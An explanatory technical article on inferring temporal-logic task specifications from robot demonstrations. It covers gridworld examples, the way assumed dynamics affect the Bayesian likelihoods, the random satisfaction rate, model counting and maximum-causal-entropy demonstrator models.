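# How assumptions about the environment and the demonstrator shape the task specification inferred from demonstrations

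## What is inferred, and what the inference has to assume

Specification inference from demonstrations is the problem of using records of someone attempting a task to recover a task specification, a formal rule that determines which sequences of events accomplish the task. The specification is usually a formula of temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually") or an automaton (a machine with finitely many internal states that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it). The problem belongs to learning from demonstration, the branch of robotics in which people show a machine what to do instead of programming it. The most closely related problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which explains the same records with a reward function. This function assigns a number to each state, and the demonstrator is assumed to be trying to maximize the total.

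Researchers began inferring specifications instead of rewards partly because a specification should still apply when the environment changes. However, the procedures that infer specifications need a model of the environment.

### A task on a grid

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. Yellow tiles recharge the robot, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off. The robot must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. If it steps on a blue tile, it must step on a brown one before going to a yellow one.

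The state is the tile on which the robot stands, and an action is an attempted move north, south, east or west. Attempts can fail. In a later version of the grid, from *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), the robot slips to the left with probability 1/32 whatever it tries to do. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given each state and action. A trace is a finite sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trace produced by someone attempting the task.

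Formally, a specification $\varphi$ is a set of traces, $\varphi \subseteq (S \times A)^{\tau}$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions and $\tau$ the length of a trace. A trace satisfies the task if and only if it is in the set. On an 8-by-8 grid with four actions there are about $10^{24}$ state-action sequences of ten steps, so in practice people write a formula that defines the set instead of listing its traces.

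Three operators are enough here. "Always *a*" holds if *a* is true at every step, and "eventually *a*" if it is true at one step or more. "*a* since *b*" holds if *b* has been true at some point and *a* has been true at every step after *b* last was. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use backward-looking versions of the first two, "historically" and "once", which come to the same thing when one judges a whole trace from its last step. The task then has three clauses:

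- always not red;
- eventually yellow;
- always: if the robot is on yellow and has at some time been on blue, then not-blue since brown.

A robot that visits water, then a drying tile, then a charger satisfies the third clause. A robot that visits the drying tile, then water, then the charger violates it, because it got wet after it last dried. An undiscounted reward that depends only on the current tile gives both robots the same total, because they visit the same three colours. The formula distinguishes them because it depends on the order of the visits.

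### What stays fixed when the surroundings change

Checking a trace against this formula means reading its colours in order, and involves no probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call such specifications abstract because they refer only to labels such as "red", so the same specification can be used on a grid with different states and actions.

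Rewards transfer less well to a changed environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and the drying tiles, which left the task "recharge and avoid lava", and learned a reward from the demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method. With a discount factor of 0.69 (each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.69), a robot that maximised this reward went around the lava and recharged. They then deleted the top-left charging tile without changing the reward or the discount factor, and the highest-scoring path now led through lava. The learned reward fixes a trade-off between touching lava and arriving late, and at 0.69 a charge that comes five steps later is worth only about 16 per cent as much. A different discount factor can correct the behaviour on the new map, but somebody has to notice the failure and search for one. The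 specification "always not red, and eventually yellow" rules out the lava path on both maps.

This is one small grid, and a sceptic could put the failure down to an unlucky number. But Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, constructed a case in which no number works. A robot wants to reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. The first of its two actions passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal cleanly with probability $1-p$ and otherwise traps the robot in a bad state for good. Only the second can succeed at all, so it is the right choice for every $p$ below 1. Now let the goal be worth 1, let each step in a bad state cost $r$, and let the discount factor be 0.8. Working out the two discounted sums, the second action scores higher when

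$$r\,(0.8 - 4p) > 0.64\,p .$$

For the same task, the penalty needed to produce the right behaviour depends on $p$, the chance of a slip. At $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. Once $p$ reaches 0.2, no penalty works, and at $p = 0.3$ the bracket is negative.

Alur and colleagues proved a general result of this type. For the task "eventually reach *b*", they give a small set of states and actions for which every discounted reward, even one with memory, favours a wrong policy under some transition probabilities. Under those probabilities, a correct policy is certain to reach *b*, but too late to earn much reward. The problem lies more in discounting than in reward as such, since the same paper gives long-run-average rewards that preserve the best policies for "eventually" and "always" tasks, whatever the transition probabilities. For "infinitely often *b*", no single reward of that type,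 defined over labels alone, does so. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, still describe learned rewards and policies as tied to the environment model used in training, and they learn automata so that a robot can learn a task in one setting and perform it in another.

A formula is only partly independent of the environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that "avoid lava" is an abstract description that maps to a different set of traces when the world changes. If someone moves a lava tile, some traces that used to satisfy the formula now violate it. If only the slip probability changes, the set stays the same by their definition, because it contains sequences of states and actions and no probabilities, but its members become more or less likely. Either change may alter the chance of satisfying the formula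 and the best way of trying to satisfy it. Once the colours along a given trace are known, whether it satisfies the formula does not depend on the dynamics.

### From demonstrations to a formula

The learner, meaning the inference procedure, starts from a set of demonstrations $X$ and a candidate class $\Phi$, the formulas among which it chooses. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, treat the choice as an application of Bayes' rule. With the assumed dynamics $M$ written out, the rule is

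$$\Pr(\varphi \mid X, M) = \frac{\Pr(X \mid \varphi, M)\,\Pr(\varphi)}{\sum_{\psi \in \Phi} \Pr(X \mid \psi, M)\,\Pr(\psi)} .$$

The prior $\Pr(\varphi)$ is how plausible a formula is before any demonstration. For example, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a prior that falls exponentially with the length of the formula's description. The likelihood $\Pr(X \mid \varphi, M)$ is the probability that someone pursuing $\varphi$ would have produced these demonstrations.

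That is a separate question from whether the demonstrations satisfy $\varphi$. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia open with a robot that heads for a yellow tile but is blown off course and never reaches it. Anyone who sees the attempted moves can still guess the task. Conversely, every trace satisfies the empty specification, which allows any behavior, but that specification does not explain the demonstrator's effort. To learn from attempts, and not just from labelled successes and failures, the learner has to predict what a demonstrator with a given aim would try to do.

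The prediction separates into two kinds of factor. For one demonstration $\xi$, write $h_t$ for the trace up to step $t$, $s_t$ for the state and $a_t$ for the action. Then

$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi, M) = \prod_t \pi^{M}_{\varphi}(a_t \mid h_t)\; P_M(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) .$$

The first factor is the probability that a demonstrator pursuing $\varphi$ takes the action she took. The second is the probability that the world responds as it did. The world responds to actions and not to intentions, so the second factor is the same for every formula, and when the learner compares two formulas under one model it cancels:

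$$\frac{\Pr(\varphi \mid \xi, M)}{\Pr(\psi \mid \xi, M)} = \frac{\Pr(\varphi)}{\Pr(\psi)} \prod_t \frac{\pi^{M}_{\varphi}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi^{M}_{\psi}(a_t \mid h_t)} .$$

The transition probabilities cancel only if the assumed dynamics give every observed transition a nonzero probability and the learner sees the actions. If an observed transition has probability zero, every formula has likelihood zero and the posterior is undefined. If the learner sees only states, it must sum over the actions that could have led from each state to the next, and the transition probabilities are no longer a common factor.

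The dynamics are still present in the superscript. A demonstrator who wants to satisfy $\varphi$ prefers actions that make success likely, and that likelihood depends on which states the actions may lead to. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compute a policy using the principle of maximum causal entropy. In that policy, the value of an action is an average over possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities.

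A single choice is enough to show the effect. Suppose that a robot can reach its yellow charger by a short route beside red lava, with probability $p$ of slipping in, or by a long route that is safe. It reaches the charger in time on either route, even if it slips into the lava. The learner weighs two formulas, "eventually yellow" and "eventually yellow, and always not red". It models the demonstrator as choosing a route with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \times \text{chance of success})$, where the rationality coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly she favours the better option. This example uses $\lambda = 10$, a value that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also used in their 2021 experiments. Under the first formula, both routes always succeed, so she takes each half the time. Under the second, which adds the lava clause, she takes the long route with probability $1/(1+e^{-10p})$.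 If she is seen on the long route, the evidence for the lava clause is as follows.

| Slip probability the learner assumes | Chance of the long route, with lava clause | Chance of the long route, without it | Odds for the clause after one demonstration | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1/32 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.2 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 to 1 | 25 to 1 |

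The demonstrations are identical in all three rows, the two formulas have equal priors, and neither formula includes slipping. Yet the five detours provide no evidence in the first row and nearly decisive evidence in the last.

Other models of the demonstrator need the dynamics too. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues assign probabilities to whole traces instead of single actions, and their model depends on the dynamics through the rate at which random behaviour satisfies each formula. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards as it reads labels. They take the dynamics and the labels as given and define what one can recover relative to that labelled model. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also assumes a demonstrator who plans with the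 transition probabilities. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a demonstration depends on the dynamics and the demonstrator, but they lack that knowledge and substitute a proxy that uses neither.

### Whose dynamics?

So far $M$ has stood for three sets of dynamics that can differ. The true dynamics determine what happens after each action. The demonstrator plans with her believed dynamics, and the learner uses its assumed dynamics to infer the task specification. Most methods treat all three as equal.

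Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, distinguished an environment's true dynamics from what the demonstrator believes them to be. In a gridworld, they simulated users who acted near-optimally given a mistaken belief about how the controls worked. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed the users knew the true dynamics, inferred the wrong rewards. The researchers recovered accurate rewards when they first estimated the users' beliefs from tasks with known rewards and used that estimate in the inference. They also had twelve people play Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The players crashed often and flew as though they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their actions ran slower than the real game. When software adjusted each action to produce in the real game the effect it would have had under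 the fitted physics, the players landed more often and crashed less.

The human evidence is indirect because nobody can observe what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the physics well enough but plan with a simpler version because it is less work. The inference is the same either way, because the demonstrator's actions depend on the dynamics she plans with, whatever her reason for using them. Their experiments concern rewards, but the same problem arises when the aim is a formula because the action probabilities have the same form. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) also infers an agent's assumed dynamics together with its reward, and it recovers both for a simulated agent whose internal model is known.

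A learner with a perfect model of the physics can still infer the wrong specification, because the transition factors, which depend on the true dynamics, cancel, while the action factors, which depend on the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, do not. In the two-route example, suppose the true slip probability is 0.3 and the demonstrator wants to avoid lava but thinks the floor is safe. By the same choice rule, she takes the short route half the time. The learner knows about the slipping and counts each short route as evidence of more than ten to one against the lava clause. It takes four long routes to outweigh one short route. Since she takes the two routes equally often, the learner will tend to conclude that she does not mind lava.

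A formula's meaning does not depend on the environment's dynamics, but using demonstrations as evidence for it relies on someone's assumptions about those dynamics. Can the formula be inferred without errors that depend on the dynamics?

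## Scoring a formula by how rarely random behaviour satisfies it

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who proposed the grid task with lava and water, derived a likelihood in which the learner's assumptions about the environment's dynamics affect the ranking of formulas through one number per formula. This number, the random satisfaction rate, is the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy the formula. A formula scores well if the demonstrations satisfy it and random behaviour rarely would.

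### From trace weights to a likelihood

The derivation starts from behaviour without any purpose. Give each trace $\xi$ a weight, the probability that the environment responds as it does in the trace, given the actions:

$$w(\xi) = \prod_t P_M(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) .$$

Someone who chose each action uniformly at random would be equally likely to choose any sequence of actions, so they would produce the trace $\xi$ with probability $r(\xi) = w(\xi)/|A|^{\tau}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ is the length of the trace.

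A demonstrator does better than that. The learner assumes that she satisfies $\varphi$ with some probability $c_\varphi$, her competence, and assumes nothing else about her. Many distributions over traces have this competence. One of them puts all the successful probability on a single favourite trace, which would be a strong claim about the demonstrator with no evidence behind it. The principle of maximum entropy selects the least committed distribution instead, which here means the one closest to random behaviour that still reaches the required competence. It has the form

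$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi, M) = \frac{w(\xi)\, e^{\lambda_\varphi \varphi(\xi)}}{Z_\varphi} ,$$

where $\varphi(\xi)$ is 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The constant $Z_\varphi$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient $\lambda_\varphi$ now multiplies the success of a whole trace, not the chance of success of a single choice.

Two conditions determine the two unknowns. Write $W_\varphi$ for the total weight of the traces that satisfy the formula and $W_{\neg\varphi}$ for the total weight of those that fail it. The probabilities must add up to one, and the satisfying traces must have total probability $c_\varphi$:

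$$Z_\varphi = e^{\lambda_\varphi} W_\varphi + W_{\neg\varphi}, \qquad c_\varphi = \frac{e^{\lambda_\varphi} W_\varphi}{Z_\varphi} .$$

It follows that $e^{\lambda_\varphi}/Z_\varphi = c_\varphi/W_\varphi$ and $1/Z_\varphi = (1-c_\varphi)/W_{\neg\varphi}$. The random satisfaction rate is the satisfying share of the total weight, $q_\varphi = W_\varphi/(W_\varphi + W_{\neg\varphi})$. Substituting gives the closed form

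$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi, M) = r(\xi) \times \begin{cases} c_\varphi / q_\varphi & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi, \\ (1-c_\varphi)/(1-q_\varphi) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

This amounts to scaling up the probabilities of the random traces that satisfy the formula until their total matches the demonstrator's success rate, and scaling down the probabilities of the rest. The proportions within each group stay the same. If random behaviour satisfies a formula a quarter of the time and the demonstrator satisfies it nine times in ten, each successful trace becomes 3.6 times as likely and each failing trace about 0.13 times as likely.

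Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis, also solves for the coefficient:

$$\lambda_\varphi = \ln\frac{c_\varphi}{1-c_\varphi} - \ln\frac{q_\varphi}{1-q_\varphi} .$$

At a competence of 0.9, this is 3.3 for a formula with a rate of 0.25 and 1.1 for one with a rate of 0.75. In this model the learner cannot choose the demonstrator's rationality separately, because the assumed competence and the dynamics determine it.

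### What is left of the dynamics

Suppose there are $m$ demonstrations, of which $N_\varphi$ satisfy the formula. Multiplying their probabilities together gives

$$\Pr(X \mid \varphi, M) = \prod_{\xi \in X} r(\xi) \times \left(\frac{c_\varphi}{q_\varphi}\right)^{N_\varphi} \left(\frac{1-c_\varphi}{1-q_\varphi}\right)^{m-N_\varphi} .$$

The assumed dynamics can change the ranking of formulas only by changing $q_\varphi$, the rate at which random behaviour satisfies each formula. The transition probabilities along the observed traces all appear in the first product, which cancels when formulas are compared, as before. Counting the satisfying demonstrations requires no probabilities. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate the competence from that count, as the satisfying share of the demonstrations, $c_\varphi = N_\varphi/m$, so it doesn't depend on the dynamics either.

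With that estimate of competence, the logarithm of the part that varies between formulas is

$$m \left[ c_\varphi \ln\frac{c_\varphi}{q_\varphi} + (1-c_\varphi)\ln\frac{1-c_\varphi}{1-q_\varphi} \right] .$$

The bracketed term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here each distribution has two outcomes, satisfying the formula or not. One uses the rate at which the demonstrations satisfy it, and the other uses the rate for random behaviour.

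However, a divergence doesn't distinguish doing better than random from doing worse, so a formula and its negation get the same score. If a demonstrator touches lava in far fewer traces than a random walker would, that is strong evidence for "always not red", but "eventually red" scores just as well, with her record treated as an unusually bad attempt at it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by requiring the demonstrator to be at least as good as random, so any formula with $c_\varphi < q_\varphi$ gets probability zero. They use a uniform prior over the remaining formulas.

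When all the demonstrations satisfy the formula, the score reduces to $(1/q_\varphi)^m$, the inverse of the probability that $m$ random traces would all satisfy it. Vazquez-Chanlatte relates the score to the size principle from research on how people learn concepts. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) models a learner who assumes that examples are drawn at random from the true concept, so a small concept that contains all the examples explains them better than a large one. For example, there are ten multiples of ten and fifty even numbers between 1 and 100, so four random draws that are all multiples of ten favour the narrower concept by $5^4$, or 625 to 1. In a deterministic environment, $q_\varphi$ is the share of action sequences that satisfy the formula, and the score matches the size principle. In a stochastic environment, the size of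 a formula, $q_\varphi$, also depends on the dynamics.

A formula can still score well when some demonstrations are failed attempts. If random behaviour satisfies a formula at a rate of 0.25 and all five demonstrations satisfy it, the factor over random behaviour is 1,024. If only four demonstrations satisfy it, the factor is about 28, which is still higher than the 4.2 for a formula with a rate of 0.75 that all five satisfy. A learner that discarded every formula with a counterexample would choose the formula with the rate of 0.75 instead.

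But the score does not depend on how the demonstrator succeeded. In the example of the short route beside lava and the long safe route, with a slip probability of 0.3, a robot that picks a route at random reaches the charger without touching lava 85 per cent of the time. Five clean arrivals therefore favour the lava clause by $(1/0.85)^5$, or about 2.3 to 1. This ratio is the same whether the robot took the long route every time or took the short route five times and was lucky. The model based on single choices gave 25 to 1 for five detours, but the maximum-entropy score loses that evidence because it treats successes on both routes alike.

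### Computing the rate

Even a learner that knows the dynamics has to calculate $q_\varphi$ by adding up the probabilities of a very large number of traces. The general problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

The simplest method is to generate random traces and count how many satisfy the formula. This is least accurate for the highest-scoring formulas, where accuracy matters most, because random traces hardly ever satisfy them. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within about 10 per cent takes around a hundred million traces. An estimate that is 10 per cent too low inflates the score by a factor of 1.7 after five demonstrations. If no trace satisfies the formula, the estimated rate is zero and the score is infinite.

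The alternative is to count instead of sample. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Rabe and Seshia (2019), in *A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems*, encode all chance events as flips of fair coins, so that a probability becomes the share of coin sequences with a given result. Take a robot that makes two moves, each of which sets its position to left or right. Wind blows towards the left and overrides each move with probability 0.5. Two fair coins per move reproduce this under random actions, one for whether the wind takes over and one for the action. The robot lands on the right only if the wind stays out of it and the action is "right", which is one outcome in four. Over two moves there are 16 coin sequences:

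- 12 of them satisfy "left after move one", a rate of 0.75;
- 4 satisfy "right after move two", a rate of 0.25;
- 3 satisfy both, a rate of 0.1875.

Other probabilities need more coins. A slip probability of 1/32 takes five, with a slip when all five come up heads. Choosing among four directions takes two more, so each step uses seven coins, and a ten-step trace on the grid uses 70 and has about $10^{21}$ outcomes. That is too many to list, so the software that does the counting, called a model counter, has to exploit structure in the problem.

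One such structure is a binary decision diagram, a branching chart that tests one coin at a time and ends in "satisfied" or "violated". Software builds it in compressed form, merging branches that continue identically and omitting tests that don't affect the outcome. For instance, once the robot has touched lava, no later coin can make "always not red" true, so the rest of that branch becomes a single "violated" endpoint. One pass through the finished diagram gives the exact rate. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia proved that for a fixed environment and a fixed automaton, the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the trace, although the number of traces grows exponentially.

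Approximate counters are sometimes much faster. One of them, ApproxMC, splits the space of solutions with random parity constraints and estimates the total from the pieces (*The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023*, 2025). The guide by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Rabe and Seshia gives the example of a drunken sailor on an 11-plank pier who falls through the middle plank if he visits it more than three times. The probability that he falls within ten steps is about 0.42. A decision diagram took around a minute to produce this answer and ApproxMC around a second, though the guide describes the comparison as anecdotal.

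A learner unsure of the dynamics can avoid recalculating from scratch how often random behaviour satisfies a formula for each guess. Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, show how to turn a Markov chain without cycles into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the probability of reaching a goal. A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. Random actions turn the robot's environment into such a chain, and it has no cycles if the state includes the time step, which always increases. If the transition probabilities are left as unknowns, the result is a polynomial. For example, if a leftward wind overrides each move with probability $u$, random actions satisfy "left after move one" with probability $(1+u)/2$ and "right after move two" with probability $(1-u)/2$. The learner can then try a different wind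 by substituting a different $u$.

*Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) applies the same separation of structure from probabilities to decision diagrams. One of its test problems is to compute the probability that several factories are all on strike at once, where each factory has its own chances of starting and ending a strike. Established tools did not get beyond about 15 factories. The paper's tool, Rubicon, handled systems with an order of magnitude more states. This saving depends on the parts of the system being largely independent, so it isn't guaranteed in an environment where everything interacts.

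### Searching with subset relations

Calculating each rate takes a fraction of a second, but scoring every candidate still takes time. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use logical relations between formulas to avoid most of the calculations.

Every trace that satisfies "always neither red nor blue" also satisfies "always not red", so random behaviour cannot satisfy the stricter formula more often than the looser one. If the same demonstrations satisfy both formulas, the stricter one scores at least as well, and the learner never needs to compute how often random behaviour satisfies the looser one.

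This argument holds under any dynamics. If two nested formulas fit the same demonstrations, a wrong model of the environment can exaggerate the gap between their scores or close it (they would tie if the learner believed that blue tiles were unreachable), but it cannot reverse their order. Errors in the dynamics can reverse the order only if the formulas are not nested or fit different demonstrations. A prior can still reverse the order of nested formulas if it penalizes the stricter one by more than the gap.

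The search arranges the candidate formulas in a diagram with "false", which no trace satisfies, at the bottom and "true", which every trace satisfies, at the top. Each link runs from a formula to a looser one that it implies. The algorithm works upwards level by level and counts the demonstrations that satisfy each formula. If a formula directly below satisfies just as many, the looser formula cannot score higher, so the algorithm skips it. Otherwise it calculates how often random behaviour satisfies the formula and compares the score with the best so far. The links depend only on logic, so the same diagram works for any dynamics as long as the colours in the formulas stay the same.

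Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on their grid task. The robot already had the rule "always not red, and eventually yellow". A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey the remaining rule, that a wet robot must dry off before it recharges. Each candidate joined the known rule to one further formula from a small grammar over the four colours. After trivially false formulas were removed, 930 candidates remained, including odd ones such as a requirement to be wet before entering lava.

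The search needed 172 rate calculations, about 18 per cent of the number needed to score every candidate. Each took 0.4 seconds on average, using simulation for a rough estimate and a decision diagram for the exact value. The run took about 95 seconds and returned the intended rule.

That is a good result for five unlabelled demonstrations, but the test was modest. The robot was given half of the task beforehand, and the other half was already in the grammar. With a uniform prior, any stricter candidate that fitted the same demonstrations and had a lower rate would have ranked above the intended rule, so the method succeeded partly because the grammar contained no such candidate. The test was also a single run on one grid, and it did not compare rankings under different assumed dynamics. One of the conference reviewers encouraged Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues to try more complex problems.

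### One set of demonstrations, three winds

The robot with two moves can show what happens when the assumed dynamics change. Suppose the learner sees five demonstrations, all with the robot on the left after move one and on the right after move two, and considers only two formulas, "left after move one" and "right after move two", with equal priors. Every demonstration satisfies both formulas, so the estimated competence is 1 for each. The odds of the first formula against the second are therefore the rate at which random behaviour satisfies the second divided by the rate at which it satisfies the first, all raised to the fifth power.

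| Wind the learner assumes | Rate of "left after move one" | Rate of "right after move two" | Odds after five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the left | 0.75 | 0.25 | 243 to 1 for "right after move two" |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | Even |
| Towards the right | 0.25 | 0.75 | 243 to 1 for "left after move one" |

If the wind blows left, the robot will often end up on the left by accident, so the learner infers that the demonstrator wanted the part that is harder to get by accident. If the wind blows right, the other part is the harder one. A learner that assumes the wrong direction becomes confident of the wrong formula, and each new demonstration of the same kind triples the odds in favour of that formula. The error is smaller when the wind is weaker. At an override probability of 0.1, the odds after five demonstrations are only 2.7 to 1.

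(The figure of 243 also relies on a competence that nobody could have. Against a leftward wind the best policy ends on the right only half the time, a limit that the maximum-entropy model ignores because, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge, it suits only deterministic environments or demonstrators who fix their actions in advance.)

The obvious explanation of the traces is that the demonstrator wanted both things, so the conjunction "left after move one and right after move two" should also be a candidate. Random behaviour satisfies it at a rate of 0.1875 under either wind and 0.25 without wind. With equal priors, it must win in all three cases because it fits the same demonstrations as its two parts and is stricter than either. It beats the better of the two simple formulas by 4.2 to 1 under either wind, and beats each of them by 32 to 1 without wind.

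But a learner that always picks the strictest formula that fits will overfit. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that using the likelihood alone tends to cause this, and counters it with a prior that favours formulas with short descriptions. Suppose such a prior makes the conjunction ten times less probable than each simple formula. The table below gives each formula's score, which is its prior weight multiplied by $(1/q_\varphi)^5$.

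| Wind the learner assumes | "Left after move one" | "Right after move two" | Both | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the left | 4.2 | 1,024 | 432 | "Right after move two" |
| None | 32 | 32 | 102 | Both |
| Towards the right | 1,024 | 4.2 | 432 | "Left after move one" |

Now each assumption about the wind leads to a different task. This happens whenever the prior penalises an extra clause by a factor between 4.2 and 32. With a smaller penalty the learner infers the conjunction under every assumption, and with a larger one the first table's results return, including the tie. The prior does not depend on the dynamics, but the evidence it has to outweigh does. Under a leftward wind, a demonstrator who cared only about ending on the right, and moved at random before that, would still be on the left after move one in all five demonstrations with probability $0.75^5$, or 0.24. A learner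 that penalises an extra clause by a factor of ten will treat this as a coincidence and leave the clause out. Without wind the probability is 1/32, so the learner includes the clause.

More demonstrations identify the right formula if it is among the candidates. With a penalty of ten, the conjunction scores highest under all three assumptions from the ninth identical demonstration onwards. If the candidates are only the two simple formulas, ten demonstrations raise the odds from 243 to 1 to about 59,000 to 1, and the assumed wind determines which formula those odds favour.

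## Predicting a demonstrator who reacts to chance events

The maximum-entropy model can overestimate how often a demonstrator could succeed in her environment, as the example of the leftward wind showed. Suppose the learner assumes that she satisfies "right after move two" with probability 0.9, although no policy can do so more than half the time. In the resulting distribution, 96 per cent of her attempts to go right on the second move succeed, because scaling up the probability of successful traces changes the modelled wind as well as the demonstrator's modelled behaviour.

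### Why a model of whole traces is too optimistic

A trace records what the environment did along with what the demonstrator did, and the factor $e^{\lambda\varphi(\xi)}$ rewards both. Write $Z(h)$ for the total weight of all the ways to continue a partial trace $h$, with each successful continuation counted $e^{\lambda}$ times. The model's probability for the next state is then

$$\Pr(s' \mid h_t, a_t) \propto P_M(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\; Z(h_t a_t s') .$$

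States from which success is likely have a large $Z$, so the model gives them a higher probability than the assumed dynamics do. The modelled demonstrator therefore takes risks as if she could foresee which ones will succeed.

The two routes to the charger show how this affects the evidence. Suppose the slip probability beside the lava is 0.3, $\lambda$ is 10, and the demonstrator wants to recharge without touching lava. In the trace model, an action that succeeds with probability $p$ has weight $p\,e^{\lambda} + (1-p)$, so she takes the long, safe route with probability 0.59, compared with 0.95 under the choice rule used earlier for these routes. A larger $\lambda$ would barely raise the 0.59, because the short route is always at least 0.7 times as likely as the long one.

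This is also why the maximum-entropy score was the same for five careful detours as for five lucky short runs. Adding the lava clause lowers the model's probability of taking the short route from 0.5 to 0.41, but raises its probability of getting past the lava on that route from 0.7 to almost 1. Together, these changes make a clean short run 1.18 times as likely as without the clause, the same ratio as for a detour.

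Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call the agent in such a model overly optimistic. The model discounts the possibility of slipping, so it does not predict that an agent will correct its course after a slip.

### Causal entropy

Their remedy is to maximise a different entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, or roughly how many bits it takes to record it. The causal entropy of the actions $A_1,\dots,A_\tau$ given the states $S_1,\dots,S_\tau$ is

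$$H(A_{1:\tau} \,\|\, S_{1:\tau}) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}) .$$

Each term conditions only on states that the demonstrator has already seen. Ordinary conditional entropy conditions every action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte compares this to the difference between describing a race live and describing it afterwards, when the commentator already knows where every runner will be.

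The maximum-causal-entropy model is the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that satisfy the formula with a given probability. The maximisation varies only the demonstrator's choices and keeps the environment's assumed transition probabilities fixed. A theorem shows that the resulting policy also minimises the worst-case log loss, which is the expected number of bits needed to record the demonstrator's actions, over all demonstrator policies that satisfy the formula with the same probability. The theorem requires the states to come from known dynamics. Vazquez-Chanlatte, citing work on robust control, hopes that the model will also tolerate small differences between the demonstrator's and the learner's understanding of the environment, but the theorem does not cover them.

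The policy comes from a recursion that starts at the end of the trace and works backwards. At the end, success is worth $\lambda$ and failure is worth nothing. Before that, for a partial trace $h_t$ that ends in state $s_t$,

$$Q(h_t, a) = \sum_{s'} P_M(s' \mid s_t, a)\, V(h_t a s') ,$$

$$V(h_t) = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\varphi(h_t) & \text{if the trace is complete,} \\ \ln \sum_a e^{Q(h_t, a)} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

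$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = e^{Q(h_t, a) - V(h_t)} .$$

$Q$ is the value of an action and $V$ is the value of a position. An action's value is the average value of the positions it may lead to. A position's value is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the available actions' values, which is a smooth version of their maximum. Using the ordinary maximum instead gives the Bellman recursion, the standard way to compute an optimal policy, so this version is called the soft Bellman recursion. The recursion runs over histories and not just states because the formula may depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the robot has been in water.

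The trace model uses the same recursion except in the first line, where $\ln \sum_{s'} P_M(s' \mid s_t, a)\, e^{V(h_t a s')}$ replaces the average. This expression is never smaller than the average, and the gap is largest when the outcome is uncertain and the possible next states differ widely in value. The trace model's optimism comes entirely from this difference. With deterministic dynamics there is only one next state, so the two expressions are equal.

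The learner supplies the dynamics in the first line, as $P_M$. Nothing in the recursion estimates them from the demonstrations.

### One decision

For the last choice before the outcome, the recursion reduces to a short formula. If action $a$ leads to success with probability $p_a$, its value is $\lambda p_a$, so

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda p_a}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda p_b}} .$$

The earlier table for the two routes uses this choice rule. The log odds between two actions are $\lambda(p_a - p_b)$, so the assumed dynamics affect the predicted odds through the difference in the chance of success, multiplied by the rationality coefficient $\lambda$. An error of 0.1 in one success probability changes the predicted odds by a factor of 2.7 at $\lambda = 10$ and by a factor of 148 at $\lambda = 50$.

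The value of an earlier action also depends on how many good options it leaves open. Suppose one move takes the robot to a place where any of its four next moves succeeds, and a second takes it to a place where only one of the four does. A perfect demonstrator would be indifferent, because she can succeed either way. At $\lambda = 10$, the soft recursion makes her four times as likely to choose the first move. This is reasonable for someone who sometimes makes mistakes, but it means that choosing the second move counts as evidence about her aim even when the environment poses no risk.

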